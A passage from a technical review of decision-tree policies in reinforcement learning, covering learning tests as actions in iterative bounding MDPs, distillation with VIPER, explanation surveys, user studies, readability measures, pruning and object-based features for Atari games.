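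In the four-cell world, an agent that follows the best one-test tree from the top-left cell goes through these steps:

| Step | Cell | Bounds on x | Bounds on y | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ask whether x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 2 | top left | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | go right | 0 |
| 3 | top right | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ask whether x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 4 | top right | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | go down | 0 |

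Steps 1 and 2 form one cycle, which corresponds to one path from the root of the tree to a leaf. Steps 3 and 4 form the next.

To read off the tree, a program looks up the policy's action when all the bounds are at their full range. If that action is a test, it becomes the root, and the program works out the new bounds for each answer and looks up the policy's action again. An ordinary action becomes a leaf. Here the full range gives "x ≤ 1", the range from 0 to 1 gives "right", and the range from 1 to 2 gives "down". The tree always acts exactly as the policy does, so the conversion loses no reward.

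The designer has to choose which thresholds the agent can test. Topin and colleagues define them as fractions of a feature's current range. With one threshold per feature, each test halves that feature's current range, so an agent in the left column that tests x twice uses x ≤ 1 and then x ≤ 0.5.

### Why the agent can't look at the state

If the agent could see its coordinates, it would have no reason to test them, and its actions could depend on them in ways that no small tree could reproduce. The policy may therefore use only the bounds. It must also be deterministic and ignore earlier steps, because each node of a tree contains a single test or action, regardless of how the agent reached it.

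This restriction creates a problem for Q-learning. In the top-right cell, going down leads to the goal and going right leads into the wall. Both moves earn a reward of 0, and after either one the agent observes the full range on every feature. The Q-learning target is therefore the same for both moves, so the update does not directly indicate that going down was better.

Topin and colleagues solve this with a second set of action values that depends on the full state. These values can differ between the goal and the top-right cell, so they provide the targets during training, while the policy still chooses its actions from the bounds alone. For PPO, the critic receives the full state instead. Such algorithms are called asymmetric because the part used only in training receives more information than the part that acts.

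### The original results against VIPER

Topin and colleagues tested three asymmetric algorithms, based on DQN, PPO and MFEC, which estimates values from the most similar situations in its memory. They compared these with VIPER, using either a DQN or an exact solution as the teacher. Besides CartPole, they used two worlds they had designed. In PrereqWorld, the agent has to make an item out of other items and loses a point for every extra step, so the best score is −4. In PotholeWorld, it drives 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane gives 10% less reward per unit, and the other two contain potholes that each deduct 5 points. The best score is 50.

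The table shows averages over 50 trials. In CartPole, all trees had a maximum depth of two.

| Method | CartPole reward | PrereqWorld reward | PrereqWorld depth | PotholeWorld reward | PotholeWorld depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, DQN teacher | 200.00 | −4.00 | 5.70 | 46.30 | 6.00 |
| VIPER, exact teacher | 200.00 | −4.00 | 6.00 | 46.31 | 9.18 |
| Questions, DQN | 198.72 | −4.08 | 4.28 | 46.92 | 5.36 |
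| Questions, PPO | 199.32 | −4.04 | 4.16 | 45.39 | 1.04 |
| Questions, MFEC | 200.00 | −4.00 | 3.92 | 49.18 | 9.74 |

In PrereqWorld, the agents that asked questions earned about as much as VIPER and had shallower trees, and the difference in size grew as Topin and colleagues added more items. In PotholeWorld, MFEC came close to the maximum. The PPO result is less impressive than it looks, because PPO's trees had an average depth of about one and earned only 0.39 more than an agent that always stays in the first lane, which earns about 45 without asking anything.

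PotholeWorld was also designed to be hard for imitation. Its best shallow tree is not a pruned version of its best deep tree, so a small tree that copies an excellent driver hits potholes it could have avoided by staying in the first lane.

### A problem with hidden information

Kohler and colleagues (2026) connect this method to the older and harder problem of acting in a partially observable Markov decision process, where the agent's observation may leave out part of the state. Here the agent observes the bounds but not the feature values. Agents usually handle hidden information by remembering past observations, but a tree has no memory. The task is therefore to find the best deterministic memoryless policy, which chooses its action from the current observation alone.

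Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best deterministic policy that uses only the current observation is NP-hard in general, even when all rewards and transition probabilities are known. Even in the four-cell world, with one question about x and one about y, a policy must choose one of six actions for each of nine possible sets of bounds, which gives 6⁹ policies, or about ten million.

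Littman's NP-hardness result doesn't show how hard a typical tree is to learn, because it concerns the worst case and tree problems are only one family of partially observable problems. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that Loch and Singh often found very good memoryless policies with a form of Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. The argument about how hidden information misleads particular learning methods is more useful.

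### How it misleads Q-learning

In a fully observed problem, one policy is best in every state, so Q-learning can improve its estimates one state at a time. This no longer holds when the agent can't tell some states apart. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, warn that Q-learning may stop being effective in partially observable problems.

Suppose each question earns a reward of 0.5 and γ is 0.99. The one-test tree is then the best deterministic policy, with an average return of 73.9. This is lower than the 99 it earns in the original world because the agent now spends half its steps on questions. From the top-right cell, a policy that always goes down would earn 99, compared with 73.9 for the tree, but it is worse overall because it never reaches the goal from the left column.

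With the same numbers, Q-learning can abandon the best tree after finding it. When all the bounds are at their full range, the agent may be in any cell. If it is in the goal, acting at once has a value of 75.13 and asking first 74.87, since an ordinary action there earns 1 and a question only 0.5. If it is in the top-right cell, going right at once has a value of 73.15 and asking first 73.88. The agent never leaves the goal after reaching it, so in a long episode most of its experience comes from there. Going right without asking then gets the higher estimate, the tree shrinks to a single leaf, and the agent gets stuck in the top row.

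### How it misleads policy gradients

Policy gradient methods search among random policies as well as deterministic ones. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) showed that the best memoryless policy may be random, as Kohler and colleagues point out. In the four-cell world, an agent can skip the questions and flip a coin between right and down. It wastes a few moves bumping into walls but always reaches the goal eventually, and its average return is about 98.

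A policy gradient method that works well should therefore end up with a coin flip between right and down rather than the tree. But to get a readable tree, the designer has to round the policy to its most probable action, which leaves "always right" or "always down", either of which has a return of 49.75.

The coin's large advantage depends on how Kohler and colleagues reward and discount questions. They apply the discount factor to questions as well as moves, so every question delays all later rewards. With a question reward of 0, the one-test tree would earn 48.8, slightly less than a single leaf, so they have to give the agent a positive reward for asking. Topin and colleagues allow a separate discount factor for questions, ideally close to 1. If it were exactly 1 and each question carried a penalty of 0.001, the tree would earn about 98.9 and beat the coin. Q-learning would also have a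 much weaker incentive to skip a question in the goal, because doing so would avoid a penalty of only 0.001.

### The experiments in the four-cell world

Kohler and colleagues created 100 versions of the wrapped problem, with question rewards spread between 0 and 1. They trained Q-learning, Sarsa, a policy gradient method and an asymmetric variant of each, running every algorithm 100 times on each version. All the algorithms stored their values or probabilities in tables, so errors from neural networks could not affect the results.

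None of the algorithms found the one-test tree at a high rate, and the most common result was a single leaf. With a question reward of 0.5, ordinary Q-learning returned a single leaf in almost all of its 100 runs. When the question reward was 1 or more, the best policy was to ask questions forever, and the algorithms reliably learned to do that.

These runs used one standard group of settings, which might have been a poor choice. In a separate experiment, Kohler and colleagues fixed the question reward at 0.5 and varied the learning rates, the amount of exploration and other settings. They tried 192 combinations for Q-learning and 768 for its asymmetric version, with ten runs of a million steps for each combination. Q-learning found the best tree in 3% of runs, but it found the best policy in about 50% of runs when it was given the full state.

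The 50% rate shows that many of the settings were bad for any version of the task, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. But hidden information may not explain the whole gap. An agent that sees the full state only has to walk to the goal, which is a simpler policy to learn than one that asks a question before every move.

Asymmetric Q-learning and Sarsa found the best tree more often than the ordinary versions. With their best settings, both found it in ten out of ten runs, while the policy gradient method, with its best settings, found it in four. Choosing the best of 768 combinations of settings favours lucky ones, but even a combination that works half the time has only about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding in all ten runs. Some settings therefore seem to work well in this world.

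Good settings are hard to find. The best ones for Q-learning make the table that sees the full state learn ten times as fast as the table that sees only the bounds, while the best ones for Sarsa make it learn one-twentieth as fast. A designer with a new task would have little to guide the choice, and searching hundreds of settings takes a lot of computation when each run takes a million steps.

### When nothing important is hidden

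Kohler and colleagues also tested a problem where the tests should be easier to learn. The agent sees one of four data points, again only through bounds, and earns a reward for labeling it correctly. The next point is random, whatever label the agent chose. One test is enough to label all four points correctly.

In this problem, the bounds are all the information the agent needs, because they determine how likely each label is to be right, and the agent's expected future reward after an answer is always the same. Kohler and colleagues show that the wrapped problem is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process with the bounds as its state. Q-learning, Sarsa and the policy gradient method all consistently found the best tree across 200 question rewards.

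Classification also removes the delayed effects of actions, so this result alone can't show that hidden information caused the earlier failures. But Q-learning also did much better in the runs with a visible state, which kept the delayed effects and changed only whether the state was hidden. Hidden information is therefore the most likely main cause in this environment.

Neural networks add a further difficulty. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) had earlier tested asymmetric PPO and a similar algorithm, TRPO, on seven classification tasks. Each task had 16 data points, which a tree of depth two could classify perfectly. Neither algorithm consistently found the best tree.

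To find out why, Kohler and colleagues built a version that stored the policy in a table and calculated action values exactly. It found the best tree every time. When they replaced the policy table with a neural network, training soon settled on worse trees. When they replaced only the exact values with a network, some runs succeeded but many failed.

They suggest that asking questions looks bad early in training because a question helps only if the agent already knows how to use the answer. At first, the agent does better by guessing a label immediately, so the probability of asking falls. It eventually recovers with the exact method but may never recover with noisy value estimates, and asymmetric PPO often ended with a tree that asked no questions.

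In the 2023 paper, Kohler and colleagues also propose a remedy for classification. Their method updates the policy using the sum of all past advantage estimates, so that errors in the estimates tend to average out. They prove that it can get as close as desired to the return of the best tree, provided the agent's actions don't affect which data point comes next. They leave the problem open for tasks where actions have lasting effects, which include nearly all tasks that call for reinforcement learning.

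### CartPole again

In the 2026 paper, Kohler and colleagues also repeat the CartPole experiment of Topin and colleagues, training each combination of settings 20 times. They use question rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 and no discounting, so questions don't delay any reward here.

| Method | Average reward in the original | Best average in the repetition | Best single tree in the repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
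| Questions, DQN | 198.72 | 53 | 160 |
| Questions, PPO | 199.32 | 139 | 175 |

The most common trees were again trivial ones that repeated the same push or ran the same test forever, and they scored about 10. Trees trained to copy a neural network typically scored 185, and the best VIPER tree reached the maximum of 200.

The DQN result is weak evidence against the original because the repetition trained for far less time. Topin and colleagues trained their DQN for a million episodes, and the repetition lasted a million steps. A single CartPole episode can take 200 steps, not counting questions. The PPO comparison is fairer because both teams trained for between three and four million steps, but they may have limited the tree's depth differently. The 2021 paper describes making questions unavailable once the tree reaches its limit, though it doesn't say whether the CartPole runs did this.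 Kohler and colleagues instead used penalties or ended the episode, because removing actions doesn't fit the standard definition of a Markov decision process. They didn't test MFEC, which had the best results in 2021.

### How far the advice reaches

Kohler and colleagues conclude that trying to overcome the hidden information is probably a poor use of research effort. They recommend copying a trained model or using trees with a fixed structure, such as those trained by gradient descent.

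This is sensible advice about learning tests as actions for someone who needs a tree now, but it has much less support as a general limit on reinforcement learning for trees. The main evidence comes from one four-cell world, with a penalty for tests that makes random policies attractive, and even there some settings worked every time. A stronger experiment would use several small problems with known best trees and a separate discount factor for tests.

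The argument also doesn't fully apply to other direct methods. A soft tree or a SYMPOL tree runs all its tests on the full state within a single step, so the agent doesn't have to learn, one action at a time, that a test is useful. Such a tree still treats all the states in a leaf alike, and Russo's results show that this causes other difficulties. Evolutionary search also avoids learning tests one by one, because it evaluates whole trees by their return.

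Copying a teacher can fail even in the four-cell world. Kohler and colleagues trained a teacher there with Q-learning and copied it with DAgger and VIPER. When the teacher chose at random between equally good actions, VIPER almost always found the best one-test tree. When the teacher instead chose whichever of those actions came first on its list, it usually went left in the goal. It then used three actions in total, which a tree with two leaves can't reproduce, and both methods found the best tree less often.

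Researchers also disagree about whether iterative bounding MDPs can be used for reinforcement learning at all. Vos and Verwer write that the method requires a complete specification of the Markov decision process and so can't be applied directly when the agent has to learn by acting. Kohler and colleagues reply that this is a misunderstanding. The method's design supports their reply, because a program can answer each question from the current feature values and pass only the ordinary actions to the environment, without knowing any transition probabilities.

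The designer needs a range for each feature. In CartPole, the velocities have no natural limits, so Topin and colleagues had to set them. When they tried a range of −10 to 10 for every feature with PPO, the trees became deeper.

Kohler and colleagues seem to misdescribe DTPO, Vos and Verwer's method. They list it among methods that fix the tree's structure in advance and learn only the contents of its nodes. But DTPO fixes only the maximum number of leaves and regrows the tree in every round, so its results can't support the advice to fix the structure. The results suggest that a program can choose a tree's tests without a teacher, as long as the agent doesn't have to learn when to test a feature.

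## What each kind of tree explains

However a designer finds the tests, the finished tree's explanations depend on what its leaves hold and whether the tree itself chooses the agent's actions. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), a review of 189 studies, lists six questions people ask about an agent: how it works, what it did or will do, why it took an action, why it didn't take another, what it would do in another situation, and how to get it to act differently. The same path through a tree can answer "why" and "why not" in more than one way.

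### One path read three ways

When an agent is in the top-left cell of the four-cell world, the test "x ≤ 1" in the one-test tree is true, so the agent goes right.

If a leaf holds only an action, the path to it gives the conditions under which the agent takes that action. The agent goes right whenever x is at most 1, whatever y is. A reader can also use the tree to answer "why not down?", because the agent would go down if x were above 1. But the tree doesn't show whether going down from the top-left cell would have been much worse than going right or just as good.

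If the leaf holds values, the reader gets a second answer to "why not down?", which is that down looked worse than right by 0.5. But this margin is wrong in both cells the leaf covers. Down is as good as right in the top-left cell and worse by 0.99 in the bottom-left cell. Here the error would only slightly mislead a person deciding whether to overrule the agent, but a leaf that covers more varied states could mislead them badly.

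Now suppose the tree is a copy of a teacher that goes right in the bottom-left cell and down in the other three. The teacher's policy is also optimal, but no tree with one test can match it everywhere, and this one differs from it only in the top-left cell. If the tree replaced the teacher, its path would fully explain each action. As an explanation of the teacher, however, the path is wrong in the top-left cell, where the example started.

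A high rate of agreement can hide this. If the teacher plays one episode of 100 steps from each of the four cells, the tree chooses the same action at 399 of the 400 steps, because the teacher spends nearly all its time in the goal. On the path for x ≤ 1, the tree matches the teacher at only two of the three steps. Anyone who uses a tree to describe another agent should therefore report agreement for each leaf as well as overall.

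*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) gives two examples of how little a model's agreement with its teacher can reveal. One teacher took the same action at every recorded step, so every model fitted to it matched it trivially. In LunarLander, a tree agreed with its teacher in 78% of states, and a logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of the features into action probabilities, agreed in 73%. Although the tree matched the teacher more often, it earned 46% of the teacher's return, while the regression earned 198%.

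When a tree that copies a teacher's values replaces the teacher, its tests and choices explain its own behaviour, but its values still estimate what the teacher would earn from each state. For instance, at a fork where only the teacher can complete the short route worth 10, the leaf would list 10 for taking that route, even though the tree would earn nothing from it.

Going right is a good idea because it takes the agent to the top-right cell, and from there one move down reaches the goal. None of these readings includes those events. A reader with a map can work them out, but few real tasks are that simple. A value takes the future into account but reduces it to one number, so a certain reward of 100 has the same value as an even chance of 200 or nothing. Bekkemoen attributes this omission to the Markov decision process itself, which requires the agent only to react to the current state.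 A fully readable agent can therefore contain no information about what happens next. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also gives long-term consequences as one reason interpretability is harder in reinforcement learning than in ordinary prediction.

Other methods try to supply the missing information about the future. According to Milani and colleagues, *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) explains an action by the trajectory the agent expects to follow from it. Reward decomposition splits each action value into parts, such as progress made and fuel burnt. A leaf that already holds action values can naturally hold these parts too, and Bekkemoen mentions that a designer can distil a model with decomposed values into a tree. But the designer has to divide up the reward before training starts.

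### Where the surveys put trees

The surveys differ on what a tree explains. Milani and colleagues classify trees under feature importance, which covers explanations that identify which features led to a single action. They say such explanations don't summarize the agent's plans or subtasks. Saulières classifies trees as explanations of the whole policy, because the main product is a readable policy and the explanation of any one action follows from it.

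Both descriptions can be right, depending on the tree's size. A four-leaf CartPole tree shows the agent's whole strategy, while a thousand-leaf tree works much as Milani and colleagues describe.

Bekkemoen calls a directly learned tree an "interpretable agent" and treats distillation as post-hoc. Bekkemoen uses a separate term, "intrinsic explainability", for methods that modify an agent before training so that it can produce explanations, for instance by adding an attention module to a network. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, by Glanois and colleagues, reserves "interpretability" for a property of the model and "explainability" for an operation carried out afterwards. It also separates interpretable inputs from interpretable decision-making. A tree can provide interpretable decision-making without interpretable inputs if its tests use features that nobody can name.

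Only Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide trees into value-based and policy-based, but they apply the division inconsistently. They list *Conservative Q-Improvement* and Custode and Iacca's evolved trees as policy-based, although both keep action values in their leaves. They class the Linear Model U-tree as value-based in their text, but also cite it in a diagram of policy approaches.

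| Survey | Tree learned directly | Tree copied from a network | Separate class for value leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues | feature importance: readable from the start | feature importance: converted afterwards | no |
| Bekkemoen | interpretable agent | post-hoc explanation | no |
| Saulières | whole policy: inherently understandable | whole policy: surrogate model | no |
| Qing and colleagues | value-based or policy-based | value-based or policy-based | yes, applied unevenly |

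Three of the four surveys thus sort trees mainly by where they came from. This helps a reader judge whether a tree describes the acting agent, but not how close the alternative actions were in value. Saulières notes which trees hold Q-values, but puts Linear Model U-trees in the same class as VIPER.

### Fifteen readers and a cart-pole

Silva and colleagues tested readability by giving 15 participants an online questionnaire with three CartPole policies: a crisp decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. A rule list is a tree in which one branch of every test leads straight to an action. The tree and the list came from the main experiments, where they had scored 499.5 and 414.4 out of 500. The researchers simplified the network by removing its activation functions and reducing its weights to binary values, so participants could do the arithmetic.

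For each policy, participants saw five states and worked out what the agent would do in each. They then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was as a decision aid. The researchers also timed them.

The type of policy clearly affected the ratings (F(2,28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001). This F value implies that policy type accounts for about 58% of the variation in ratings, once differences between participants are set aside. The tree (t = 6.02) and the list (t = 4.24) were both rated significantly higher than the network, and both were significantly faster to use. Participants were also very consistent in which policies they were slow to use. The test on times gives a statistic of 26, close to the maximum of 30, which would mean that all 15 participants had the same order of speed for the three policies.

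These effects are large, and they would probably have been larger with the full network instead of the simplified one. When participants saw the full network at the end, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

The study doesn't show that people understand trees, because its two hypotheses concern ratings and times, and the published tests don't cover whether the predictions were correct. Even a participant who traces five states correctly may not notice what the policy does overall or where it would fail. All three policies gave only actions, so the study didn't test whether values in the leaves would help.

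Milani and colleagues found that only 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed included a user study, and they warn that asking whether people believe an explanation is useful isn't enough. Qing and colleagues list how researchers evaluated each self-explaining agent in their survey. According to the list, none of its eight decision-tree methods was tested for whether users could predict the agent's actions. The list leaves out Silva and colleagues' study.

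### Later studies with people

For *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, researchers asked 19 AI experts which of four types of policy seemed the most interpretable. They told the experts that they only had to understand the principle of each policy, not read it carefully. The answers therefore measure experts' impressions of a format, a kind of evidence that Milani and colleagues consider incomplete.

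*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) used very small trees in a study of people working with an artificial teammate. The trained trees had two leaves in one task and three in the other. Even so, the interface added annotations to make them easier to read.

The newest study, by Qian and colleagues, is larger. The researchers showed 50 people states from the game Ms. Pac-Man together with a tree copied from a neural network. Participants worked out the tree's action in four trials, and the researchers recorded accuracy and response time. At the end, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

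Accuracy is a useful addition to ratings and times, but the researchers tested only the tree, to keep the task short, so the study can't show that a tree is easier to follow than a regression or a small network. The tree's tests also use unnamed quantities that a neural network extracts from the screen. One path checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and then chooses action 7. A person can follow this path perfectly by comparing numbers, without knowing why the agent chose that action. High accuracy would therefore show that people can simulate the tree, but not that they understand the agent. Qian and colleagues list assigning a meaning to each feature as future work.

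None of these studies was a hard test for trees. A fairer test would compare a large tree with a very small network or a short formula, all using meaningful features, by asking people to find a mistake in each policy.

### Measuring readability without readers

Because user studies are expensive, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses two automatic measurements as proxies for a reader's effort. The time a program takes to compute one action represents the effort of tracing one decision, and the program's size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy.

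They first rewrote every policy as a plain Python program with each operation written out. A tree becomes a set of nested if-statements, and a linear policy for MountainCar becomes three weighted sums and a search for the largest. This step was essential because when they measured the policies in their original form, those of the same type got almost the same scores regardless of size.

Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 policies that copy existing neural networks, roughly 35,000 of them for classic control tasks such as CartPole. The policies came in 15 types: a linear one, five sizes of ordinary tree, five of oblique tree and four of small neural network. Trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by the time a policy takes to run. A network could still be more readable by size than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because a program runs through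 only one path of a tree but has to store all of them.

No type of policy offered the best compromise between reward and readability in every task. A small network did best in LunarLander, while a tree did best in Pong. Policies could sometimes be made more readable without losing reward, as in LunarLander, where simplifying them didn't lower reward up to a point. The number of features in the state was the best predictor of how readable a good policy would be, accounting for 81% of the predictive importance for the time measure and 36% for size.

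Kohler and colleagues also conclude that a policy needs a minimum level of interpretability to solve Pong. This can't be true in general, because the neural network they copied reaches the passing score they set. The less readable copies were probably just poor copies. The result still shows that a readable policy can outperform a less readable one made in the same way.

The method's main weakness is that an operation that is easy for a computer can be hard for a person. A computer multiplies a speed by −30.830 about as easily as it compares the speed with a threshold, but the comparison is easier for a person. The time measure therefore probably understates the advantage of simple tests over weighted sums. Neither measure accounts for whether a feature means anything to the reader. The size measure can even favor obscure names, since a program that calls a feature "s[0]" is shorter than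 one that calls it "position".

Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, for example that people find trees easier than formulas. A stronger check would be to time people on a sample of the 40,000 policies and see whether the ranking by time agrees with the ranking by the measures.

### Pruning a copied tree

A tree-growing program often produces more leaves than the policy needs. Ringer and Tokic found that a CartPole tree grows much larger than necessary if the settings allow it. They compared three ways of shrinking such trees after distillation.

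Two of them use only the tree and its training examples. One cuts every branch at a maximum depth, and the other turns a node into a leaf once most of its examples share an action. The third runs the policy, counts how often the agent visits each node, and tries removing the least visited ones. Visits alone are a poor guide, because a branch that the agent rarely uses may be the one that saves it from a crash. The program therefore runs the smaller tree and accepts the cut only if the reward stays above

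minimum = min( max(R − Δ, Φ), Γ )

Here R is the reward of the last accepted tree, Δ the largest loss allowed in one step, Φ the lowest acceptable reward overall, and Γ the original reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earns 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160. If the last accepted tree earned 185, the next must earn at least 175 (R − Δ). If the last one earned 230 by luck, the next needs only 190 (Γ) instead of 220 (R − Δ), so one lucky run doesn't block all further pruning. Φ keeps many small losses from adding up to a reward below 160.

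To save time, the program removes nodes in batches. If removing a batch lowers the reward too much, the program splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. After each removal, it merges neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing what the agent does.

This third method did best in most tasks. In one example it was able to reduce a CartPole tree from eight leaves to six at no cost in reward. In most tasks, reward fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply past a certain size. The results for LunarLander with continuous actions are less orderly:

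| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 87% of the original tree's reward with a thirty-second of its leaves, and did much better than the tree with 116 leaves. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can improve a tree by removing branches that fit the training examples too closely. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since rewards varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations from 91 to 164. A designer who picks the best tree from a long series should test it again on new episodes, because the highest score is probably partly luck.

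Pruning also affects action trees and value trees differently. Suppose two neighbouring leaves both choose "push right", but the action is worth 60 in one and 20 in the other. Merging them doesn't change the policy of an action tree, but in a value tree the merged leaf would hold an average of about 40, and the reader could no longer tell a safe situation from a dangerous one. Keeping that information requires keeping the test that separates the two leaves, so a value tree will usually stay larger.

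### Whether node count measures understanding

Most papers on tree policies measure readability by the number of nodes or leaves. Kohler and colleagues object that a reader doesn't visit every node to follow a decision. If both LunarLander trees were balanced, cutting 1,024 leaves to 32 would shorten a single decision only from ten tests to five, but it would remove about 97% of what someone has to read to check the whole policy.

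Trees with the same number of nodes can also differ greatly in the effort they take to use. A balanced tree with 16 leaves needs four tests for every decision. A rule list with 16 leaves may need as many as 15, but the average is about two if half of the remaining states leave the list at each test. In Silva and colleagues' study, the list had the larger advantage over the network in speed, while the tree had the larger advantage in ratings. The published analysis doesn't compare the list and the tree directly, but the pattern suggests that speed of use and perceived clarity differ.

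Node count also doesn't reflect what the nodes contain. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge this limitation of their own measure, noting that a larger tree with clear attributes may be more readable than a smaller one without them. The count is the same whether a leaf holds one action, four action values or a formula with nine numbers. With four possible actions, a tree of 16 leaves contains either 16 actions or 64 values.

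Node count is a reasonable way to compare trees for the same task if they use the same features, type of test and type of leaf, and their redundant leaves have been merged. It is a poor basis for claiming that a policy is understandable, or for comparing a tree of actions with a tree of values. For those purposes, researchers should at least also report the average number of tests per decision, weighted by how often the agent visits each leaf, and the amount of information in the leaves.

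### A study of action leaves and value leaves

A direct comparison would use a single tree, so that all participants see the same tests and chosen actions. One group would see only the action in each leaf. A second group would also see accurate values for all the actions. A third would instead see inaccurate values that still rank the actions correctly, as the values in a trained value-based tree may well do. The task should be small enough for a computer to calculate the true values, as in the Frozen Lake environment, but too large for participants to solve in their heads.

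Participants should do more than predict the next action, since they don't need the values for that and the values may only slow them down. They could name the second-best action and say how much expected return would be lost by overruling the agent. They could also look for a mistake the researchers have planted in the tree, which is closer to how Marton and colleagues discovered the wall-following agent in DistShift. Participants should also state how confident they are in each answer. If the third group is as confident as the second but wrong more often, this would show that values in the leaves can create false trust.

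Such a study would need more than 15 people, because the difference between two versions of the same tree is probably much smaller than the difference between a tree and a network. Researchers need about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them.

A second experiment should let each method build its own tree under the same leaf limit. Holding the tests fixed isolates the effect of the leaves on the reader, but it doesn't account for the extra tests a tree may need to store accurate values. If people did better with values on a shared tree but worse with the trees that value-based training produced, it might be best to train the tree for its actions, then run the finished policy to estimate the values in each leaf.

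## Whether readable trees can handle images and larger problems

Most of the trees so far test quantities that a person can name, such as an angle or a speed. An Atari frame contains no such quantities, only 210 × 160 coloured pixels. A test like "the pixel in row 90, column 41 is bright" is true whether the ball, a paddle or a digit of the score is there, and it may become false when the ball moves by one pixel. A person who reads the test therefore learns almost nothing about the game.

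Pixel tests also make trees large. To find a one-pixel ball in a frame of 105 × 80 pixels, a tree that tests single pixels rules out one position at a time and may need 8,399 tests. If it can test the ball's coordinates, 14 tests are enough. VIPER's Pong tree was readable because Bastani and colleagues gave it positions and velocities. When these aren't supplied, another program has to extract the features from the image, and readers have to understand that program too in order to understand the policy.

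### Sprites and learned objects

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, use a simple extractor that treats the most common colour as the background and groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into sprites, the small images that make up a game's characters and objects. The tree receives each sprite's position and velocity. The researchers chose these features, but nobody has to label the sprites.

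They fitted trees to the actions of Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, in 13 games. In episodes not used for training, the tree chose the same action as the network 90% of the time in Pong and 98% in Breakout, but only 58% in Boxing. The boxers' moving arms produce many different sprites, and no feature gives one boxer's position relative to the other. When the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, agreement in Space Invaders fell from 99.5% to 65.3%. Atari games have little randomness of their own, so the test episodes without these repeats may have closely resembled the training episodes.

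These figures measure only agreement, not how well the trees would play. In Breakout, the ball and paddle have the same colour, so the extractor merges them into a new sprite when they touch. A reader who doesn't know this could also easily misread a test on that sprite.

*Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) leaves the choice of features to a neural network. Its system, RAMi, learns to separate an image into a few objects, describe each with a short list of numbers, and redraw the image from those numbers. In Flappy Bird, where a bird flies between pillars, RAMi finds the background, the pillars and the bird. To learn what a number means, a person varies it and sees how the redrawn image changes. One number represents the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar.

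RAMi's tree has value leaves that predict advantages instead of full action values, which removes the part of the value that all actions share. A search program looks several tests ahead and weighs accuracy against the length of the tree's description. The Flappy Bird results separate the effect of the features from that of the search. Variance reduction measures how much of the variation in advantages the tests account for, so higher is better.

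| Features | Tree-growing method | Leaves | Variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | CART | 1,007 | 0.0851 |
| Learned objects | CART | 204 | 0.0823 |
| Learned objects | RAMi's search | 62 | 0.0853 |

The learned features removed about four fifths of the leaves, and the better search removed more than two thirds of the rest. But the extractor and the tree also take the agent's action and the reward that followed as inputs. An agent can't know these before it acts, so the tree can explain the network afterwards but can't directly replace it.

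Liu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with reinforcement learning. All 12 recognised what the learned features meant, compared with seven for saliency maps and four for a tree that tests groups of pixels. The interviews covered only Flappy Bird, a visually simple game. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not have a clear meaning in every game.

### Named concepts and a flaw in Pong

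*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that use features chosen by people. A concept bottleneck forces a model to base its decisions on a layer of named quantities. Here the first layer lists the objects and their properties, and the second computes relations between them, such as the distance between two objects along one axis. A small neural network learns to act on these quantities, and VIPER copies the network into a tree. One path in the Skiing tree sends the skier right when the horizontal distance to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

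People can also guide these agents by removing concepts they consider irrelevant or by adding rewards based on the concepts. The table compares the agents' average game scores with those of a network that plays from the screen.

| Game | Concepts, guided | Concepts, unguided | Network on pixels | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 69.0 | 97.1 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
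| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −4,336 |

Agents using named concepts still played well, but the pixel network is a weak baseline in some games. In an older version of Kangaroo, the same kind of network scored 13,297. Guidance can also hurt performance. The guided agent scored lower in Boxing, perhaps because the researchers had removed the objects' previous positions, so it couldn't tell how the boxers were moving.

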